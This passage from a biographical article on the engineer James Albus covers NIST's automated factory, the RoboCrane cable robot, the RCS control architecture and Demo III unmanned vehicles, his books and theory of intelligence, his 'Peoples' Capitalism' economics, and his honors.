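Many small manufacturers, which the factory was supposed to help, found it too elaborate for their needs. It also did not achieve its larger goal of letting any company connect machines from different makers, and such systems still needed extra programming when the AMRF closed in 1995. By 2000 Albus no longer favored a factory without people. He told Zenzen that the goal should be to make workers more productive, with people and machines each doing what they do best. The control architecture was more successful. Zenzen cites two Carnegie Mellon University professors who in 1988 called it the most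 popular architecture for factory control.

Albus wrote that the AMRF was partly responsible for the law that turned NBS into NIST, and the historical evidence supports him. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina wanted regional centers to pass the AMRF's technology on to small companies. He put them into a bill that became part of the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, which also renamed the bureau. John Lyons, a former director of NIST, told Zenzen that without the AMRF "we would still be NBS." Lyons had helped start the project, and Albus was among those who read Zenzen's draft, but the National Academy of Sciences also called the AMRF the catalyst for the legislation in a report.

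"Partly responsible" is about right, because there were other reasons as well. Congress was worried about competition from Japan and Germany, and the new name came from Hollings's aide Pat Windham, who thought the old one gave people too little idea of what the bureau did. Windham first suggested National Institute of Technology, but a House staff member insisted on keeping the word "Standards".

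### RoboCrane

A load hanging from an ordinary crane swings like a pendulum and turns on its cable. The winch cannot stop either movement because neither changes the length of the cable. In the 1980s and 1990s, Albus, Nicholas Dagalakis, Roger Bostelman and others at NIST developed RoboCrane, which holds a platform with six cables and six winches. The arrangement is an upside-down version of the six-legged base under many flight simulators.

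The six cables hang in pairs from three points on an overhead frame. The two cables in each pair run to different corners of a triangular platform, so each corner also has two cables. The six cable lengths control the platform's position and rotation, each described by three numbers. The computer calculates each length separately as |**p** + **b** − **a**|, where **a** is the position of the cable's upper end, **p** is the desired position of the platform's center, and **b** is the offset from the center to the cable's corner after the desired rotation.

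As long as all six cables are tight, the platform cannot move without changing the length of at least one of them. Pushing it therefore means stretching a steel cable, which takes far more force than making a hanging load swing. This makes the platform steady enough to carry tools such as saws, grinders and welding torches as well as loads.

But cables can only pull, so RoboCrane relies on the platform's weight to keep them tight. In a simpler case, where a weight W hangs from two cables that lean in opposite directions at an angle θ from vertical, one cable goes slack when a sideways push reaches W tan θ. This is 58 percent of the weight at 30 degrees and 18 percent at 10 degrees. For the same reason, RoboCrane is less steady when the platform is far below the frame, where the cables are nearly vertical.

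### Space robots and machine tools

NASA adopted a version of RCS, called NASREM, as the standard design for a robot that was to help build and maintain its space station. Albus listed this among the system's successes, but NASA cancelled the robot in 1991, before it flew.

The Enhanced Machine Controller, which Albus, Barbera and Fred Proctor developed in the 1990s, lasted much longer. It was an open, RCS-based control program for machine tools, and General Motors tested it at an engine and transmission plant in Flint, Michigan. NIST released the code to the public, and volunteers developed it into LinuxCNC, a free program that hobbyists and small workshops still use to run mills, lathes and other machines.

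### The Demo III vehicles

RCS also controlled vehicles. Albus reported that an Army truck running it had driven on a highway at 100 kilometers per hour, with a computer steering by camera alone. In 1998 the Army Research Laboratory chose 4D/RCS for Demo III, a program to develop small unmanned scout vehicles. The program's goals were speeds of 20 miles per hour across country and 40 on roads, by day and by night. The "4D" refers to three dimensions of space and one of time, an approach the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had developed for driverless cars.

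*Autonomous Mobility for the Demo III Experimental Unmanned Vehicles*, by Lacaze, Murphy and DelGiono, describes how the vehicles planned their routes. A soldier gave a general command, and each planning layer in turn worked out the path in more detail. The upper layers used an elevation map with one point every 30 meters. Such a map can show a hill but not a log or a ditch, so the vehicle had to detect those with its own sensors.

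The main experiment in the Army's test plan had runs of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 meters, at high and low speed, on easier and harder terrain, and with and without a line of sight. The planners also wanted to see how these factors interacted, for example whether higher speed caused more trouble on harder ground. The plan included runs with human drivers for comparison, but in one part of the test the human runs were on different days, when conditions could have changed.

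Albus wrote that the vehicles drove more than 550 kilometers through desert, woods and a mock town, in clear weather, rain and snow, and that they needed no operator help for over 90 percent of both the time and the distance. This is impressive for the early 2000s, but the vehicles could still have needed help for up to about 55 kilometers. The figures also don't show how often they needed it. A vehicle that needs help every few hundred meters takes up most of an operator's attention, even if its total time with help is the same as that of a vehicle that rarely needs help and can work almost alone.

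According to Albus, these tests led the Army to move unmanned ground vehicles into the next phase of procurement. He expected all of the Army's future combat vehicles to use a navigation system based on 4D/RCS, but the Defense Department cancelled the program for those vehicles, Future Combat Systems, in 2009. The Army was still testing prototypes in 2025. SAE Mobilus' *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype* (2025) describes an exercise that July in the country of Georgia, where soldiers assessed a self-driving off-road vehicle for delivering supplies.

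### Brooks's objection

While Albus was adding layers and world models to RCS, Rodney Brooks of MIT argued that robots could do without such models. He was criticizing machines like Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s and early 1970s that built a model of a room and planned its route in the model before it moved. This was slow, and any mistake in the model carried into the later steps. Brooks also thought that researchers were doing the hardest part themselves when they decided in advance which few facts about the world the robot had to represent. He held that "the world is its own best model," so he preferred to let the robot keep sensing its surroundings.

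Brooks's robots had layers too, but each layer was a complete behavior that connected sensors to motors. The lowest kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it toward distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, and if the higher layer failed, the lower ones kept working.

The layered design of RCS is a good answer to the complaint about speed. Each layer has its own model and feedback loop, so the lowest layers can react within a fraction of a second while the upper ones are still planning, and actions don't have to wait for a single central model. This is what Albus meant when he wrote that RCS combines deliberative and reactive control.

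His answer on choosing the right facts was weaker. Albus held that control engineers do not have this problem, because they measure the variables that matter and ignore the rest. This works in a factory, where engineers choose the parts and tools and can paint the windows black if the light is wrong. Outdoors, a vehicle has to distinguish tall grass it can drive through from a rock hidden in the grass, and nobody can list all such cases beforehand. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found basic shortcomings in perception for autonomous driving and ranked perception as the Army's highest research priority in the field.

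Still, a robot that only reacts to what is in front of it cannot plan a two-kilometer route around a swamp. Most later mobile robots combined maps with fast reactions, which is closer to RCS than to Brooks's early machines. Even iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, added mapping to its more expensive Roomba vacuum cleaners starting in 2015, though the first Roomba, in 2002, had cleaned without a map.

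Robots of 2025 and 2026 often keep the layers but learn much of what goes in them. In Helix, which the American company Figure introduced for its humanoid robots in February 2025, a large model trained on images and text interprets the scene and the spoken instruction seven to nine times per second. A smaller network uses the result to direct the arms and hands 200 times per second. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, also uses one model to plan the steps of a task and another to turn each step into movement. Engineers still usually design the layers around these models, including the control of individual motors, the limits on force and speed, and the emergency stop. Off-road vehicles often divide the work differently. A learned model estimates which ground is safe to drive on, and a conventional planner searches for a route across it. Albus and Barbera would have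 recognized the division by speed, but their team wrote by hand most of the rules that these robots learn from examples.

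## Books, collaborators, later research and honors

Albus wrote or co-wrote six books. The first and last are about economics, and the other four are about brains, robots and control.

| Year | Title | Co-authors | Main argument or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | *Peoples' Capitalism* | None | Public investment in industry should pay every citizen a dividend |
| 1981 | *Brains, Behavior, and Robotics* | None | The brain is a hierarchy of controllers, and engineers can build robots the same way |
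| 2001 | *Engineering of Mind* | Alexander Meystel | One architecture can describe intelligence in both brains and machines |
| 2001 | *The RCS Handbook* | Veysel Gazi, Mathew Moore, Kevin Passino, William Shackleford, Fred Proctor | How to write layered control software |
| 2002 | *Intelligent Systems* | Alexander Meystel | Intelligence depends on working at several levels of detail at once |
| 2011 | *Path to a Better World* | None | Citizens should buy shares in industry on credit |

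The first book grew out of *The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (Albus, 1975), an article in the April issue of the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, and took its subtitle from the article's title. *Brains, Behavior, and Robotics* came from the book division of BYTE, the magazine that had run his series on the brain. It begins with neurons and the senses, works up to planning, and ends with robots and their future uses. *The RCS Handbook* is a practical manual for NIST's free control software, and Albus is the last of its six authors.

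iUniverse, a self-publishing company, released *Path to a Better World* (Albus, 2011) on 28 November 2011, seven months after Albus died. The publisher calls it his fifth book, probably because that count leaves out the handbook.

### Alexander Meystel

Meystel (1935–2010) came from Leningrad and grew up in Odessa. He earned his doctorate in 1965 at a machine-tool research institute in Moscow and spent 17 years designing numerically controlled machines. He emigrated to the United States in 1978, taught at the University of Florida, and moved in 1984 to Drexel University in Philadelphia, where he stayed until he retired in 2005. He also worked at NIST as a guest researcher.

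Meystel brought to his books with Albus a more general theory of why layers help, based on planning at several levels of detail. RCS itself had layers long before the two worked together. For a robot finding a route across a map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, a full search covers a million squares. If the robot starts with a coarse map, on which each square stands for a 10-by-10 block, it has only 10,000 squares to search. If the best coarse route passes through 100 blocks, the robot then searches the fine map only in a strip three blocks wide along that route, or 30,000 squares. Together, the two searches cover 4 percent of the original million. The disadvantage is that the coarse map can merge a wall and a narrow gate into one impassable block, in which case the robot will never look for the gate.

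In *Intelligent Systems*, where Meystel is the first author, a system builds and uses such levels by grouping details into larger units, focusing on the units that matter, and searching through combinations of them. Meystel was also interested in semiotics, the study of signs and their meanings. Alberto Lacaze wrote papers with Meystel and Albus in the 1990s and later worked on route planning for the Army's Demo III vehicles. He went on to co-found Robotic Research, one of the two companies where Albus worked part-time at the end of his life.

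### The 1991 theory of intelligence

The books with Meystel expanded a theory that Albus had published ten years earlier. In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, Albus (1991) defined intelligence as the ability to "act appropriately in an uncertain environment". An appropriate action makes success more likely, and success means reaching subgoals that serve the system's ultimate goal. That goal comes from outside the system. Natural selection has made it the spreading of genes for animals, and designers, programmers and operators choose it for machines.

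This definition applies to systems as simple as a thermostat and to people as capable as Einstein. It does not require learning, so an insect that acts successfully on instinct counts as intelligent. This breadth helps an engineer compare very different systems, but it gives odd results for people. For example, someone who decides not to have children does badly at the goal Albus assigned to living things, even if they pursue their own goals cleverly.

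The theory gives brains the same architecture as RCS, with the same four parts in every layer. Albus assigned the stretch reflex to the lowest layer, the cerebellum to the second, the primary motor cortex to the third and the basal ganglia to the fourth. Each layer works roughly ten times more slowly than the one below, partly because nested feedback loops tend to become unstable if they run at similar speeds. His seven-layer example ranges from three milliseconds, fast enough for the quickest human reflexes, to one day, a factor of about 12 per layer. Albus acknowledged that real brains are messier, and cited a count of 84 known or suspected pathways between 19 visual areas, which is hard to fit into a single stack of layers.

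As in RCS, perception works by correcting the world model's predictions. Leaving out the terms for expected change, the rule is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the system relies on its senses relative to its model. If a robot's model predicts a wall 10 meters away, its sensors measure 12 meters and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 10.5 meters. When the predictions for an object match the observations closely enough, the system recognizes the object and becomes less likely to switch to another interpretation. Albus used this to explain the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to face one way or the other but never both at once. It could also explain how people follow speech through short bursts of noise, since the model fills in the missing sound. But a system that relies too much on its model will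 perceive only what the model predicts, and Albus suggested that some hallucinations arise in this way.

The basic idea behind this part of the theory goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, and neuroscientists have since developed it much further under the name predictive coding.

Albus also treated emotions as estimates of how good or bad things are. Fear marks something to avoid, and love marks something to approach and protect. He even suggested an equation for happiness. It starts with a balance, B, which is success minus expectation, plus hope minus frustration, love minus hate, comfort minus fear, and joy minus despair. Then:

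happiness = B + k × (rate of change of B)

If k is 3 and a person's balance is 4 and rising by 1 per unit of time, their happiness is 7. Once the balance levels off at 4, their happiness drops to 4, although nothing has become worse. Lowering expectations raises the balance directly, but hope tends to fall too, and a sudden loss of hope hurts. Albus therefore thought that lowering expectations works only if people do it very slowly or if their expectations are already low.

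The equation is only an illustration. Albus cited no measurements for it, gave every term the same weight, and expected the weights to differ from one brain to another. He also used the word "theorem" loosely, for statements he felt could be shown to be true, and admitted that most of them had no proof.

He also argued that machines need value judgments, because without them a machine has no basis for choosing even between left and right. The argument is convincing about decisions, but it does not show that a machine would feel anything. For example, a route planner can assign a high penalty to the edge of a cliff, probably without feeling any fear.

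### Answers to the critics of machine intelligence

In his autobiographical essay, Albus replied to several thinkers who he said doubted that computation could match the human brain, including John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Roger Penrose. He also named a "Peter Dreyfus", presumably the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. One doubt was about abduction, or reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it.

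Albus answered that all perception already works by guessing and testing. The brain guesses what is out there, predicts what it will sense next, and becomes more or less confident in the guess depending on the result. Engineers had used the same procedure for decades in the Kalman filter, which can track an aircraft from noisy radar readings.

The Kalman filter is good evidence that a machine can guess and test, but it only estimates quantities that its designer has already chosen. A filter that tracks a planet cannot come up with the idea that planets move in ellipses. The recognition system in the 1991 theory is more flexible because it tries out different stored objects, though it still needs some way to acquire new kinds of object.

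Another doubt concerned symbol grounding, the problem of how symbols inside a computer can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. Albus wrote that only linguists, semioticists and philosophers considered this a problem, although his main co-author worked on semiotics. He argued that every symbol in a control system stands for a real object, event or state, and that the sensors keep it up to date.

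Philosophers might find this incomplete because a sensor reading can fit more than one meaning. Suppose a robot's controller sets a variable called "part present" when something breaks a light beam between the gripper's fingers. A rag or a technician's finger would set it too. The programmer would call that a mistake, because the variable is supposed to mean that a part is present. But nothing in this controller distinguishes a part from anything else that breaks the beam, so the narrower meaning seems to come from the programmer.

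More sensors would help, because the robot could detect that the rag weighed too little and did not fit the clamp. It is much less clear how this would work for ideas such as debt or next Tuesday, which no sensor measures. In 1991 Albus listed "the disposition of the gods" among the things a world model might record.

### The Decade of the Mind and the cortex

Albus became more optimistic about the science of mind as he got older. In 1991 he expected much about intelligence to remain beyond human understanding for a very long time. In *Engineering Intelligent Systems*, Albus (1998) saw good evidence that science was solving the old mysteries of the mind. In *The Engineering of Mind*, Albus (1999) still called the mind mysterious but thought that many of its components, such as memory and attention, were becoming well defined.

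In May 2007 he took part in a symposium at George Mason University's Krasnow Institute on a proposed "Decade of the Mind", a successor to the US government's Decade of the Brain in the 1990s. That September, Albus, Bekey and colleagues (2007) argued for the initiative in a one-page letter to *Science*, *A proposal for a decade of the mind initiative*. They called for research on healing mental disorders, understanding the mind, improving education and building computer models of the mind.

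Albus's name comes first among the ten signatories only because the list is alphabetical. James Olds, director of the Krasnow Institute for Advanced Study, was the main organizer. In the blog post *What Makes Up My Mind?*, Modha (2007), another signatory, quoted a *Washington Post* article that credits Olds with gathering the participants. Albus probably did more than sign the letter, though, because a page from the institute names him beside Olds, ahead of the speakers.

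The campaign sought $4 billion over ten years. In Popular Science (2009), Olds compared this with the budget of the Human Genome Project, which eventually cost $2.7 billion. The government did not fund the proposal. In 2013 President Obama announced a different program, the BRAIN Initiative, which first focused on tools for recording brain activity.

Albus joined the Krasnow Institute in June 2008, after leaving NIST, and worked on how the cortex might store and process information. *A Model of Computation and Representation in the Brain*, published in 2010, treats each small column of cortex as one computing unit together with the connected part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. In the model, each unit holds a record with a list of properties and pointers that work like web links to other records.

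He had already described such records in 1991, using the example of a farm visitor who sees a cow named Bertha. The visitor's record for Bertha contains her position, color, weight of 1,050 pounds and a link to the herd. It also contains the visitor's feelings about her, with a score of 3 for attraction and −2 for slight fear. Each point in the visitor's image of Bertha has a pointer to this record, so the visitor can recognize a black-and-white patch as a cow and decide to keep some distance.

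Albus had shown in detail how a brain could work like a well-designed database. The cortex does contain columns, and its visual areas contain maps in which neurons respond to edges and motion, but there is much less evidence that a column stores pointers as a computer does.

### Intelligent machines and Peoples' Capitalism

Albus expected that machines would soon equal or exceed human intelligence for many applications. This has come true, though mostly through large neural networks that learn from data, not through architectures like his. He also thought such machines could produce enough wealth to end poverty, but only if many people owned them. If a small group kept most of the shares, he argued in *Path to a Better World*, companies would replace workers, wages would fall, and growth would slow because fewer people could afford to buy things.

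In the 1976 version of Peoples' Capitalism, a public fund would borrow from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invest the money in industry and pay the profits to all citizens as equal dividends. The main economic objection is that the fund would cause inflation by bidding up the price of labor and materials before the new factories had produced anything. To prevent this, Albus proposed compulsory saving. The government would withhold part of people's pay, with a larger share from high earners, and repay it later through savings bonds. In the 2011 version, the bonds last five years and the government adjusts the deductions every month to keep prices stable. This could work in principle, since lower consumption frees workers and materials for investment. But the savers eventually get their money back with interest, so if the new factories are not productive by then, the plan only postpones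 inflation. No government tried it, and in his CV Albus called the impact of his economic ideas "slight".

By 2011 Albus had also replaced the public fund in his proposal with personal investments. Citizens would borrow through local banks, invest in approved funds, repay the loans from the profits and keep the rest. Dividends would no longer be equal, because they would depend on the funds each person chose. People would also bear any losses the government didn't cover. Someone who borrows $10,000 at 4 percent and earns 7 percent makes $300 a year before repaying any of the loan, but loses $100 a year if the fund earns only 3 percent. A dividend large enough to live on would also require a lot of capital. At a 7 percent return, $14,000 a year requires $200,000 per adult, with the loans already paid off. Albus allowed three or four decades for the change.

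Other people had similar ideas. The lawyer Louis Kelso had argued since the 1950s that workers should buy shares on credit and repay the loans from the profits. Alaska created a public investment fund in 1976, the year of Albus's first book, and has paid residents equal yearly dividends from it since 1982. Alaska's fund shows that a government can run such a scheme for decades, but it started with oil revenue, so it does not test Albus's plan to start with borrowed money.

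His premise about jobs is also open to dispute. According to IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, many observers reject the idea that robots destroy jobs, and earlier fears of mass unemployment proved false when the economy recovered. Broader ownership could still be worthwhile if most people keep their jobs, because machines may shift income from workers to owners. The economist Richard Freeman made a similar case in *Ownership When AI Robots Do More of the Work*, which recommends employee ownership, profit-sharing, pension funds and public wealth funds. A reviewer objected in BlueInk Review's *Path to a Better World* (2013) that the gap between rich and poor could keep growing even if nobody lived in poverty. Albus, who wanted a minimum income but no limit on wealth, admitted this himself.

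Albus does not seem to have written about intelligent machines escaping human control. The dangers he describes at the start of *Path to a Better World* are unemployment, poverty, inequality and civil unrest. In 1991 he mentioned the belief that machines with emotions would be dangerous, but replied only that machines cannot be intelligent without value judgments. His definition of intelligence may help explain the omission. It assumes that people choose a machine's goals, and does not address the possibility that the machine will pursue those goals in ways they did not intend.

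### Honors

In 1984 Albus received the Joseph F. Engelberger Award, the American robot industry's main prize, named after a founder of the first industrial robot company. The King of Sweden presented it at an international robot symposium that October, according to the biographical note in Albus's 1991 paper.

The same note lists the Gold and Silver Medals of the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, and NIST's Applied Research Award, so he had received all three by 1991. A biographical sketch from 2004 adds the Jacob Rabinow Award, the Presidential Rank Award of Meritorious Executive (given to senior civil servants), and a research and development award from the Japan Industrial Robot Association. He probably received these between 1991 and 2004, and the Japanese award likely came early in that period because the association dropped "Industrial" from its name in 1994. NIST's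 prize for applied research is now called the Jacob Rabinow Applied Research Award, so the sketch may list one prize twice.
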